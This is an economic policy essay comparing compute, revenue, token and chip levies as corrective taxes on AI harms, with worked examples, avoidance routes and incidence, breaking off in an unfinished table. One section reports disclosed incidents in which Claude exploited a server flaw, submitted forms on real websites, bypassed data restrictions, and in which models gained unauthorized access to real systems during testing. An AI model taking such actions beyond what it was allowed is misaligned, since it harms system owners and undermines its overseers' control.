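Compute and revenue are proxies for harm, and a tax on a proxy usually achieves less than a tax on the harm itself. To measure the difference, Fullerton and colleagues model an economy that produces a clean good and a dirty one. Firms make the dirty good from labor and emissions. The government already taxes wages at 40%.

An emissions tax makes firms switch from emissions to labor, which Fullerton and colleagues call the substitution effect. It also raises prices, which reduces sales, and they call this the output effect. An output tax has only the output effect, so introducing a small one achieves less than half as much as an emissions tax.

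The loss is larger the more easily firms can substitute labor for emissions when they make the dirty good. If every unit always caused the same emissions, the two taxes would be equivalent. For an AI service, a revenue levy therefore works worst where the company could easily make the service safer. If a few simple checks would stop most of the fraud that people commit with a voice-cloning service, a levy on its revenue fails to bring about most of the available improvement. Little is lost if the service would do much the same harm however carefully the company ran it.

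#### How high to set a tax on output

Fullerton and colleagues conclude that an output tax should raise the product's price by as much as the ideal emissions tax would have. They say a government should neither set a lower rate because an output tax is crude nor set a higher one to make up for the missing substitution effect.

In their example, emissions do harm equal to 30% of what firms spend on them. The best emissions tax is only 24%, because higher prices reduce what people can buy with their wages and so add to the distortion from the existing tax on labor. Emissions account for half the cost of the dirty good, so the emissions tax would raise its price by 12%. The output tax should therefore also be 12%.

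To apply this rule to AI, officials would estimate the expected harm per dollar of revenue. If the harm were 10% of revenue, the levy would be 10%, or 8% with the same adjustment for taxes on labor. Officials would base the estimate on developers' current practices, since a revenue levy gives developers no reason to improve them. Fullerton and colleagues point out that an output tax requires officials to estimate the ratio of emissions to output only once, while an emissions tax requires continuous measurement. An AI levy would lose some of this advantage, because each new generation of models could change the ratio.

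#### Why compute is a different kind of proxy

The "less than half" finding doesn't carry over to a compute levy. Fullerton and colleagues say that to study a tax on an input correlated with pollution, they would have to add that input to their model. A compute levy does have a substitution effect, since developers use less compute for each unit of output. Whether this reduces harm depends on what they use instead. If the danger comes from the scale of training, hiring more researchers and using fewer chips reduces it. But if the danger comes from what the model can do, and the researchers can build an equally capable model with less compute, the levy raises costs without reducing the danger.

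Economists don't yet know how easily AI labs can make this substitution. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates it using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of the paper's model, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labor is 2.58, so a 10% rise in the price of compute would lead a lab to use about 22% less of it per researcher. The other version accounts for larger models needing larger experiments. Its estimate is close to zero, which would mean that labs hardly change the mix.

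Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every lab used one-third as much compute for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls their findings inconclusive. It suggests that labs could run an experiment giving teams random amounts of labor and compute. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both.

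#### When the same tax covers different levels of harm

Two developers can owe the same levy and do very different amounts of harm. *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* (Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues, 2018) shows how to estimate the resulting loss. Under certain conditions, a proxy tax achieves a share of the ideal tax's gain equal to R², the share of the variation in harm that the proxy explains. With a single proxy, R² is the square of the correlation between the proxy and harm. If the correlation between a model's training compute and its external harm were 0.7, a compute levy would achieve about half the gain.

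Jacobsen and colleagues apply the method to cars. US fuel-economy rules treat two cars with the same rating alike, even if one typically travels much farther before it is scrapped. In their data, the rating explains only 29% of the variation in lifetime carbon emissions, so a policy based on it achieves about 29% of the possible gain. Errors in the laboratory test behind the ratings matter much less, since a policy based on an older, less accurate test still achieves more than 95% of the gain.

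Nobody has comparable data on the harm from individual AI models. If AI resembles cars in this respect, small errors in counting operations would matter much less than differences in harm among models trained with the same number of operations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that developers can estimate training compute before they build a model and that outsiders may be able to verify it. But the report considers compute a weak predictor of risk because compute doesn't reflect how people distribute and use the model. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) suggests that statistics on a model's use can measure risk well but may be hard to collect. A revenue levy avoids that difficulty, but revenue can come from harmless or harmful uses.

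The calculation for cars takes the available models as given, so it leaves out any gain from making them cleaner. A government that taxed a proxy for AI risk could therefore lose both because the levy would be wrong for many AI models and because it wouldn't reward developers for making any of them safer.

Shavell finds that if a government must charge everyone the same rate, it should set that rate at the average harm. Suppose each training run causes $2 million of expected harm at one developer and $18 million at another. The levy would be $10 million per run. The safer developer would give up runs worth $5 million that cause only $2 million of harm, while the more dangerous one would carry out runs worth $12 million that cause $18 million. Charging different rates for different kinds of models would reduce both errors, as long as officials could tell which kinds were more dangerous.

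## Which harms follow compute and which follow use

Whether to tax compute or revenue depends on how each harm comes about. Faivre and Cen's rule is to charge near the user when harm grows with use, and near production when production itself does lasting harm. Under this rule, a charge near the user works only if demand responds to price and users have a less harmful alternative that the tax doesn't cover. In either case, the company that pays has to be able to reduce the taxed quantity, or the tax can't change the company's behavior.

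Electricity is their example of harm that grows with use, since every extra kilowatt-hour adds to the strain on the grid. Their example of irreversible harm, a frontier model that anyone can get without safeguards, fits the rule less well, because the harm comes from releasing the model, which is a separate decision from training it. By the time a developer decides whether to publish a model's parameters, it has already paid any levy on training and can't recover the money by keeping them private. A training levy may therefore reduce how many dangerous models developers could release, but it gives them no reason to hold back the ones they have. To change the decision to release, a government would have to collect part of the levy at release, or refund part of it to developers that keep the parameters secure.

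The table applies the rule to six harms.

| Harm | What it mainly grows with | Closest tax base |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | The model's capability and the developer's own use of it | Compute for training and internal use |
| Misuse of open-weight models | The model's capability when released | Training compute, charged at release |
| Cyberattacks | Attackers' use and the capability of the best models | Neither compute nor revenue alone |
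| Misinformation | How many people see and believe it | Use, though only roughly |
| Loss of privacy | How sensitive the data is | Data, if a tax is suitable at all |
| Dependence on AI | How much thinking people hand over | Use |

Loss of control gives the clearest case for charging upstream, because a model could escape its developer's control before any customer has used it. Developers also use their models to build better ones. Davidson (2026) estimates in *Updates from METR report* that AI labor has already made AI research about twice as fast. That work uses compute but earns no revenue.

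Faivre and Cen suggest taxing unusually high profits to address the risks of very large models, including catastrophe. This fits poorly with their own rule because, as they acknowledge, such a tax doesn't put a price on any particular harm, and a developer that trained a dangerous model at a loss would pay nothing.

Misinformation grows with use, but tokens and revenue are both poor measures of it. A forged 300-word letter might mislead a million people, while a 100,000-word book of falsehoods that nobody reads does no harm. A fixed tax per token would come to over 300 times as much for the book. The condition about demand also fails, because propagandists, like scammers, spend so little on tokens that even a high tax would hardly deter them.

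Privacy loss can begin in training, when a developer uses personal data, or later, when a company stores what users type. Neither compute nor revenue measures how sensitive the data is. A small model trained on 10,000 patients' records could expose far more private information than a frontier model trained on published books. A levy on personal data would track the harm more closely, but Faivre and Cen object that putting any price on privacy violations suggests some are acceptable, and that even the largest feasible payment may fall far short of what the victims lose.

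### Dependence on AI

*Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) models a harm that builds up slowly as people let AI do their thinking. In the model, skills fade unless people practice them. Suppose a worker with a skill level of 100 forgets 5% a year and regains 5 points a year by doing all her own work, so she stays at 100. If she hands all her work to AI, her skill falls to about 60 after ten years. She may not notice, because her output looks fine until the AI fails or she meets a problem it can't solve.

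Much of that loss is her own, and a corrective levy should leave it out. Meng identifies three costs to other people. When many people use the same AI systems, the systems' mistakes affect all of them at once. Fewer people can catch those mistakes. And workers who would rather keep practicing have to match the output of colleagues who don't.

Calm periods make the problem worse. People in the model judge the risk of a serious AI failure by how often they have seen one. If they start with an estimate of 10% a year and lower it by a fifth after each quiet year, their estimate will be about 3% after five years. Meanwhile, the true risk has grown along with their dependence on AI. Meng therefore proposes a tax on AI use that would rise with society's overall dependence, making it highest after a long calm, when people felt safest.

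Dependence on AI meets Faivre and Cen's conditions better than misinformation does, since an office worker might well write more of her own reports if AI cost more. But a token tax would charge a student who has a chatbot quiz her the same as one who has it write her essays, and in Meng's model only the second student becomes more dependent. The evidence for lasting harm is also limited. Meng cites an experiment in which AI helped professionals finish writing tasks 37% faster, and another in which consultants who relied heavily on AI did worse on problems beyond its ability. Both date from 2023 and show immediate effects, so they don't establish that people lose skills over time.

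### Harm without a sale

A levy on revenue covers harmful use only if someone pays for that use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which nobody paid. During tests and the company's own work, its model Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some cases involved the websites of US federal, state and local government agencies. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide.

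Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than incidents it had disclosed earlier. In one of those disclosures, it said some of its most powerful models, including one used only internally, had gained unauthorized access to real systems during security testing. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

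A revenue levy would have raised nothing in any of these cases, and a levy on all compute would have raised very little. Suppose a test uses a million tokens on a model with 100 billion parameters. It takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, so at $10 per 10¹⁸ operations the levy is $2. The developer owes that $2 whether or not the test environment is connected to the internet. After the incidents, Anthropic restricted some kinds of internet access during testing, which would not have reduced what it owed under either levy.

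Criminals can also do harm with a model without buying anything from its developer. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." The software, designed for authorized security tests, directs AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses. The NCSC had seen no new kinds of weakness, but attackers were finding familiar ones faster and more cheaply.

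This harm grows with use, so a charge near the user fits Faivre and Cen's rule. But the developer doesn't bill an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own servers, so a government has no bill to add a tax to. A levy on chips or rented servers would reach the attacker, though it would be small compared with what a successful attack might bring in. A levy on training would have reached only the developer, and if it exempted runs below 10²⁵ operations, it might not have applied to a cheap model at all. If an attacker uses illegally resold access, the AI company may still bill someone for the tokens, but a tax of 2% or 3% would hardly discourage the attacker.

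Some of the danger comes from making models more capable. A week after that warning, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* said that progress in frontier models was changing the risks for all organizations. If a new model can find flaws that earlier models missed, the developer creates that danger in training, even if attackers do the damage later. A levy on frontier training would apply to this part of the risk but do little about attackers who use existing models to exploit known weaknesses.

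### Three developers and two levies

An invented example shows how much the choice of tax base can matter. Alder sells a frontier model. Birch trains a model more than half the size of Alder's and gives it away. Cedar uses little compute but runs a popular service that clones voices and generates images. Suppose that all the harm arises in training, and that the government sets each levy to raise $1.9 billion, which equals the total harm. The compute levy is then about $11.5 million per unit of compute, and the revenue levy is 12.6%.

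| Developer | Compute (units) | Revenue | Harm from training | Compute levy | Revenue levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 100 | $10 billion | $1 billion | $1.15 billion | $1.26 billion |
| Birch | 60 | $0.1 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.69 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Cedar | 5 | $5 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.06 billion | $0.63 billion |

Under the compute levy, each developer pays roughly the value of the harm it does to other people. Under the revenue levy, Cedar pays six times the harm it does, and Birch pays almost nothing. Raising the rate wouldn't make Birch pay enough, because even taking all its revenue would cover only an eighth of the harm it does.

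If the harm arises when consumers use the models and totals $1.45 billion, the compute levy falls to about $8.8 million per unit and the revenue levy to 9.6%.

| Developer | Harm from consumer use | Compute levy | Revenue levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $0.5 billion | $0.88 billion | $0.96 billion |
| Birch | $0.05 billion | $0.53 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Cedar | $0.9 billion | $0.04 billion | $0.48 billion |

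The compute levy now charges Birch more than ten times the harm it does and charges Cedar almost nothing. The revenue levy tracks harm more closely, but it still charges Alder nearly double the harm it does and Cedar only about half. Cedar does 18 cents of harm for each dollar it earns, while Alder does 5 cents, so no single rate can match the harm from both. Charging a higher rate for voice cloning than for office work would correct much of this mismatch. The example also counts only consumer use. If attackers did another $500 million of harm with copies of Birch's model, Birch's revenue and its bill at a given tax rate would stay the same.

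If both kinds of harm occur, the government can use both levies. Alder then does $1.5 billion of harm and pays $2.11 billion, Birch does $0.85 billion and pays $0.70 billion, and Cedar does $1 billion and pays $0.54 billion. Only Alder overpays, by $0.61 billion. If the government raised the same total from compute alone, overpayments would add up to $0.90 billion, or $0.83 billion if it used revenue alone. Faivre and Cen also see taxes at different points in the supply chain as compatible.

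If the risk from training rises steeply with scale, a levy based on average harm will be too low for the largest runs, even if it raises the right total.

### How capability drifts away from compute

The example also treats a unit of compute as a fixed amount of danger, although training keeps getting more efficient. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves in somewhere between about 2 and 22 months.

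Suppose a developer uses 10²⁷ operations to train a model and pays a levy of $10 billion. If the compute requirement halves every 22 months, another developer could train an equally capable model two years later and pay $4.7 billion. If it halves every year, the levy would be $2.5 billion. If it halves every two months, the fast end of the range, the levy would be about $2.4 million. To keep the charge on a given capability constant, officials would have to double the rate with each halving, and they wouldn't know how quickly the requirement was falling until afterward.

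According to the same history, growth in compute contributed more to performance than better algorithms did. Compute can therefore indicate fairly well which of this year's models is most capable, even as it becomes a poor way to compare them with models from a few years ago.

Progress may now be faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, analyzes OpenAI's data on 13 of its models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

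The loss alone doesn't show whether OpenAI used better methods or just more compute. If it used more compute, a compute levy would have risen as the models improved. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a reply to METR on the forum LessWrong, suggests OpenAI did both. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems, applied two years of research at once and began larger runs. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who thinks greater efficiency, more than additional compute, explains a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

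The faster fall in loss does not mean that overall capability is improving seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader measures show no matching break in trend. METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how much models gain from producing more tokens.

#### When developers improve at different rates

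A government could deal with a general gain in efficiency by raising the rate for everyone, but that doesn't work when only one developer improves. Suppose Birch finds a method that doubles what it gets from each operation, so its training does $1.6 billion of harm instead of $0.8 billion. A compute levy that raised enough to match the new total harm of $2.7 billion would charge Birch only $0.98 billion. Alder would pay $1.64 billion, though its harm is still $1 billion.

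Large developers may also gain more from the same discovery. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model for each token, might make a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. Each operation in the larger run would then be worth more than three and a half times as much as one in the smaller run, but a flat levy would charge the same for both. If danger increases with capability, this is a reason for the rate to rise with the size of the run.

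#### Capability from later training and inference

Pretraining accounts for less of a model's capability than it once did. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining losses, although they were released almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two came from later stages of training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. GPT-4o and o3 also had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

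Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares reasoning models with others on several measures. The reasoning models made a single jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast. A levy on pretraining alone would miss most of this improvement. A levy that also counted reinforcement learning operations would capture part of it, but reasoning models also use extra compute each time they answer a question.

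A levy on all compute would include those operations, but it would charge the same for harmless and harmful reasoning. At $10 per 10¹⁸ operations, someone who had a 100-billion-parameter model use 100 million tokens to design a pathogen would pay $200, and so would a chemist who used as many tokens to look for a drug. As more capability comes from inference, a compute levy works more like a charge on use and becomes less able to single out the decision to build a dangerous model.

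Officials could try taxing a direct measure of a model's ability, but pretraining loss would be a poor choice. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A tax based on it would therefore have treated GPT-4o and o3 almost alike. Mowshowitz adds that loss varies with a developer's data and with how its model divides text into tokens, so a tax office couldn't safely compare different companies' figures.

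## How each levy can be avoided

Alder, Birch and Cedar all paid what they owed, but real companies would look for ways to owe less. The important question for a corrective levy is whether reducing the bill also reduces the harm. A developer that halves a training run to save tax may make a catastrophe less likely, but one that carries out the same run in another country only moves the risk there.

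### Moving compute abroad

ITIF argues that a US compute tax would send investment abroad without slowing AI worldwide. AI companies are already looking for sites in other countries as state and federal policymakers resist building in the US. ITIF names Brazil and Mexico as the newest hotspots. Faivre and Cen also expect that taxes on data centers' electricity or water could lead companies to shop for the lowest rate.

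How many developers would leave depends on the rate. A training run might cost $1 billion in Texas and $1.1 billion in Brazil. If the United States charges $50 million, the developer stays and pays. If it charges $300 million, the developer leaves, the Treasury collects nothing, and the run costs $100 million more. ITIF therefore slightly overstates its case, because even a levy that drives training abroad makes it somewhat more expensive. But the cost of leaving limits how much one country can charge. Few developers would stay at the earlier rate of $10 per 10¹⁸ operations, which would add $10 billion to a run of 10²⁷ operations whose compute costs $2 billion to $3 billion.

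Bayesian Investor, who supports a temporary compute tax, concedes that data centers might relocate but points out that latency, the delay while data travels between a user and a server, partly keeps them where they are. Latency matters for a chatbot but hardly at all for training, since no customer is waiting for an answer. A levy on frontier training would therefore fall on the work that developers could most easily move abroad.

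Moving a data center relieves its old neighbors of local harms, such as strain on the power grid. But moving a dangerous training run to another country protects nobody, because a pandemic or an escaped model would spread across borders. The risk could even grow if the new host country had weaker security rules.

A developer can rent computing power abroad instead of building anything there. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could generally rent the same chips in other countries. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that rented foreign chips and smuggled chips make up almost half of China's AI compute. Megaspeed, a Singaporean supplier, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. ServerNews'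 *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts China's remote use of foreign chips at the equivalent of 1 million Nvidia H100s this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

That forecast came out before the US government acted. In November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), issued a rule to stop companies from getting around the restrictions through data centers in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center anywhere in the world that provides significant compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The rule also covers chips whose owner takes on such customers later.

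Congress could design a levy the same way, charging American developers for training wherever they do it. Foreign cloud companies would have to report what their American customers use, much as foreign banks already report Americans' accounts. An American developer could then avoid the levy only by moving its headquarters abroad, though developers that were never American would still owe nothing.

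### Smuggled chips

On December 3, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about how restricted chips reach China. In his opening statement, the committee's chairman, Senator Tim Scott, listed smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang had insisted for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. He now told the senators that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, but said the company had complied with the controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

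Huang blamed chip smuggling on a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale gives someone a chance to divert it. Officials can easily count chips as they leave the factory but may lose track of them a few sales later, which weakens the argument that compute is easy to tax because a few companies supply it.

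Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI used two methods. One was to add up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjust for false allegations and undetected cases. The other was to estimate how much dealers sell on China's gray market. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling has been detected. Epoch AI's central guess is about a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion.

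Smuggling on this scale could support frontier training. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s, less than a sixth of Epoch AI's middle estimate, would complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month if they were in one place.

A high levy would also make evasion more profitable than it is now. Epoch AI suggests that smuggled hardware can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A levy of three to five times the price of compute would make an untaxed chip worth more than that. If evaders face a one in four chance of detection, the penalty for evading $10 million in tax must exceed $40 million for paying the tax to be cheaper on average.

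Even so, China's gray market is a poor guide to how American developers would behave. Epoch AI notes that selling these chips isn't illegal inside China, so buyers there don't have to hide from their own government. A frontier training run would be much harder to hide for a US company with a gigawatt campus, thousands of employees and outside investors. Smaller operators and those in countries that don't cooperate are more likely to evade the levy.

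Officials can also check sales records against other evidence. Grunewald describes a Bangkok company that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Those servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Trade records can also reveal discrepancies. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used trade and company records to trace several routes, including purchases by universities. This evidence tends to emerge after the chips have gone.

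#### What chip tracking can tell a tax office

Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared ways to check where exported chips are, including inspections, video calls, inventory software and satellite positioning. One of them, Jacob Feldgoise, told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that only two methods are good enough for now: sending an inspector, and timing how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometers of the server. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals in any of the more than 10 million scenarios the researchers simulated.

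Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed shows how hard inspections can be. Nvidia at first found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed had reportedly imported. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

Both methods establish where a chip is, but not what it has been computing. Knowing a chip's location would be enough to enforce a tax on owning it. Enforcing a levy on training operations would also require records of use, which the chip's owner usually keeps.

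### Thresholds and labels

The November rule applies to data centers that provide the companies it covers with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance," a US government measure of chip power. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Running for a year at the efficiency assumed earlier, that many chips could perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the 10²⁵ allowance in the example training levy.

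To stop companies from splitting up their capacity, BIS counts "linked" data centers together, meaning those that share work over a network as if they were one. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to assess whether BIS might count those sites together, and whether to separate the compute that serves Chinese customers. Tax lawyers would presumably give similar advice about a levy.

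Splitting capacity might reduce the risk from training. Chips that train one model exchange data constantly, so a developer that really divided its chips among ten unconnected sites would struggle to train a very large model. Splitting would not reduce the risk from use, because ten unconnected sites can run as many copies of a finished model as ten linked ones.

Developers could also stay under a threshold by training a small model on a frontier model's answers, a technique called distillation. The small model gains some of the larger one's abilities with far fewer operations, so the tax falls by more than the danger does.

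A developer could avoid part of a levy on training compute by recording some of its training as inference. Suppose it uses 10²⁶ operations for pretraining and another 10²⁶ for reinforcement learning, and records the reinforcement learning as inference. Its bill falls by half, but its model is just as capable, so the relabeling does nothing to reduce risk. Irwin and colleagues note that large cloud companies already record what type of work their customers run, which would help to catch a developer that rents its chips, but a developer with its own data centers would label its own work. Charging the same rate for training and inference would remove the incentive to relabel, but it would also tax the running of every chatbot.

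The line between AI and other computing is also unclear. Faivre and Cen ask whether the electricity used to produce a page of search results counts as AI-related if the results later help to train a model.

### Counting tokens

A company could underpay a token tax without moving any equipment, because nobody else sees everything its model does. Irwin and colleagues describe several ways. A company can often divide the same text into tokens in more than one valid way and report the smallest count. It can charge customers for an expensive model while running a cheaper one. It can also leave out a reasoning model's hidden tokens. If a model writes 4,000 hidden tokens of reasoning and then a 500-token answer, an auditor who sees only the answer will miss eight-ninths of the total.

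Irwin and colleagues propose an audit in three stages, which the company supplying the compute would carry out:

1. It compares the AI company's reported count with its own records, without access to the model's internal workings.
2. If that fails, it applies a standard charge based on average token use for that kind of model.
3. If that also fails, the AI company must show outside auditors how its model generates text.

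Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers haven't yet solved the technical problems in the first two stages. A government that introduced the tax now would have to go straight to the third stage, which AI companies would resist because it exposes their trade secrets.

If the standard charge reflects average use, a company whose model uses twice the average would save money by failing the first check. Officials could prevent this by setting the charge above average use, as Sweden did when it assumed higher emissions than usual for any plant without a meter. The audit also depends on the compute supplier being independent. Google runs its models in its own data centers, so it would be checking itself. Irwin and colleagues would impose the same duties on companies that supply their own compute, but that doesn't replace an independent check.

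A fixed charge per token requires the full audit, but the exact count matters less for the percentage tax that Irwin and colleagues propose, because officials can check what customers paid.

#### Building in-house

A company can avoid a deployment levy by running an open-weight model on its own servers. Under a 3% tax that covers businesses, a bank that spends $10 million a year on AI would save $300,000 a year by switching, which might not cover the cost of the engineers needed to run the model. Almost anyone would switch if the rate were high enough to match the harm from scam emails, which was 100 times the price of the tokens in the earlier example.

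This kind of avoidance can make the harm worse. An AI company can suspend a customer that uses its service to write malware, but no outsider can cut off someone running a model on private servers. Irwin and colleagues suggest both an international registry of advanced chips and hardware that can verify how its owner uses it. A token tax that reached private servers would therefore need much the same chip tracking as a compute tax.

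### Defining revenue and shifting profit

Companies can count revenue in different ways, even though it seems easier to measure. News reports in September put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion. In October, Axios put it at $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026), and reported that the higher figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. A 3% tax on a full year's revenue at those levels would be $2.1 billion by the first method and $1.5 billion by the second.

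Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a developer's model, and the cloud company keeps $20. The developer's revenue could be counted as either $100 or $80. If the law taxes only what the developer receives, the developer can let the cloud company keep $40 and take the extra $20 back as a discount on servers. Taxing the full $100 that the customer pays would prevent this. Casar's bill covers certain dealings between related companies, but the cloud company may be unrelated to the developer.

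Bundling has a similar effect. A software company might sell an office program for $20 a month and an AI assistant for $10. It could sell them together for $30 and bill $29 for the program. A 10% AI tax would then fall from $1 to 10 cents, even though customers used the assistant as much as before. Officials could tax the assistant at its separate price, but the company could stop selling it separately. Norway faced a comparable problem with oil companies that sell to their own affiliates, and it taxes them on a price that officials set.

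Companies can avoid taxes on profit in a more familiar way, by shifting the profit abroad. Irwin and colleagues describe how multinational companies transfer software and other intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. An AI company with $1 billion of sales and $400 million of profit in France would owe $100 million at a 25% rate. If it paid $380 million to an affiliate in a low-tax country for the right to use its own model, its French profit would fall to $20 million and it would owe $5 million. A 3% levy on its French sales would be $30 million in both cases. Companies could use the same method to avoid the tax on unusually high profits that Faivre and Cen suggest for very large models.

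#### How companies responded to digital services taxes

European taxes on digital services are the closest precedent for an AI revenue tax. Since 2020, Britain has charged 2% on what large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. The National Audit Office reported in 2022 that the tax had raised £358 million in its first year, 30% more than forecast. The companies stayed in Britain, but Google added a surcharge to advertisements shown there and Amazon raised its fees for third-party sellers.

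Britain's experience suggests that a country can collect a levy based on where users are, even from companies that are good at shifting profits. But Britain's tax applies to the fees Amazon charges other sellers and not to Amazon's own retail sales, which gives Amazon an advantage over those sellers. A levy on AI sales would similarly favor a developer that used its best model to compete with its customers instead of selling it to them.

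### What one country can do alone

Each base leaves a different gap for a country that acts without others.

| Levy on | Within one country's reach | Out of reach without cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Compute inside its borders | Data centers that cost more to move than to tax | Training that goes abroad |
| Compute its own companies use anywhere | Domestic developers, including those that rent foreign chips | Foreign developers, and reliable records from foreign data centers |
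| Chips at first sale | For the United States, most of the world's AI chips | Chips from Chinese designers |
| Sales to its own users | Any company that sells there | Models that nobody sells there |

The United States, unlike other countries, could tax Nvidia's and AMD's sales of AI chips worldwide because both companies are American. A developer could not avoid that tax by moving to Brazil. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so Congress would have to draft the tax carefully. The tax would also give foreign buyers a reason to choose Chinese chips.

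For most other countries, a levy on users is easier to collect but harder to defend against US retaliation. Canada scrapped its digital services tax in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks. Irwin and colleagues expect a group of countries to withstand US pressure better, noting that the European Union passed its privacy and AI laws despite US opposition.

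A levy on compute also needs broader international agreement than a levy on sales. If ten countries taxed compute, their frontier training could move to an eleventh that didn't, and a country that hopes to attract data centers, as the United Arab Emirates does, gains by staying out. An agreement to tax sales is useful with any number of members, because companies can't move each member's customers elsewhere.

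A large market could use that advantage to charge for training done elsewhere. The EU's AI Act already covers models sold in Europe, wherever companies trained them. If the levy on a training run were $100 million and 30% of the model's sales were in Europe, the EU could charge $30 million, and moving the run to another country would not change the bill. Other markets could collect the rest, but they would have to agree on how to divide the total so that a developer didn't owe the full $100 million in each. A developer that kept its model for internal use would have no sales to divide, so only the country where it is based or where its chips run could charge it.

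## Who ends up paying

A company that can't avoid a levy may still be able to pass it on. If a government taxes AI chips, Nvidia can raise its prices, AI companies can then raise theirs, and an accountant with a chatbot subscription may end up paying part of the tax. Who pays affects how much harm a corrective levy prevents, as well as how fair it is, because the levy gives people no reason to use less AI if the prices they pay don't rise.

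### Chipmakers and their customers

In a competitive market, most of a tax falls on whichever side can't easily change how much it buys or sells. Fullerton and Metcalf (2002), in *Tax Incidence*, survey the theory, which divides the burden using two elasticities. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which sellers increase output when the price rises 1%, and the demand elasticity is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases. For a small levy:

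Buyers' share = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Suppose a government charges $1,000 per AI chip, and the demand elasticity is 0.8. The last column shows how far sales would fall if the levy were 10% of the chip's price.

| Situation | Supply elasticity | Buyers pay | Chipmakers pay | Fall in sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
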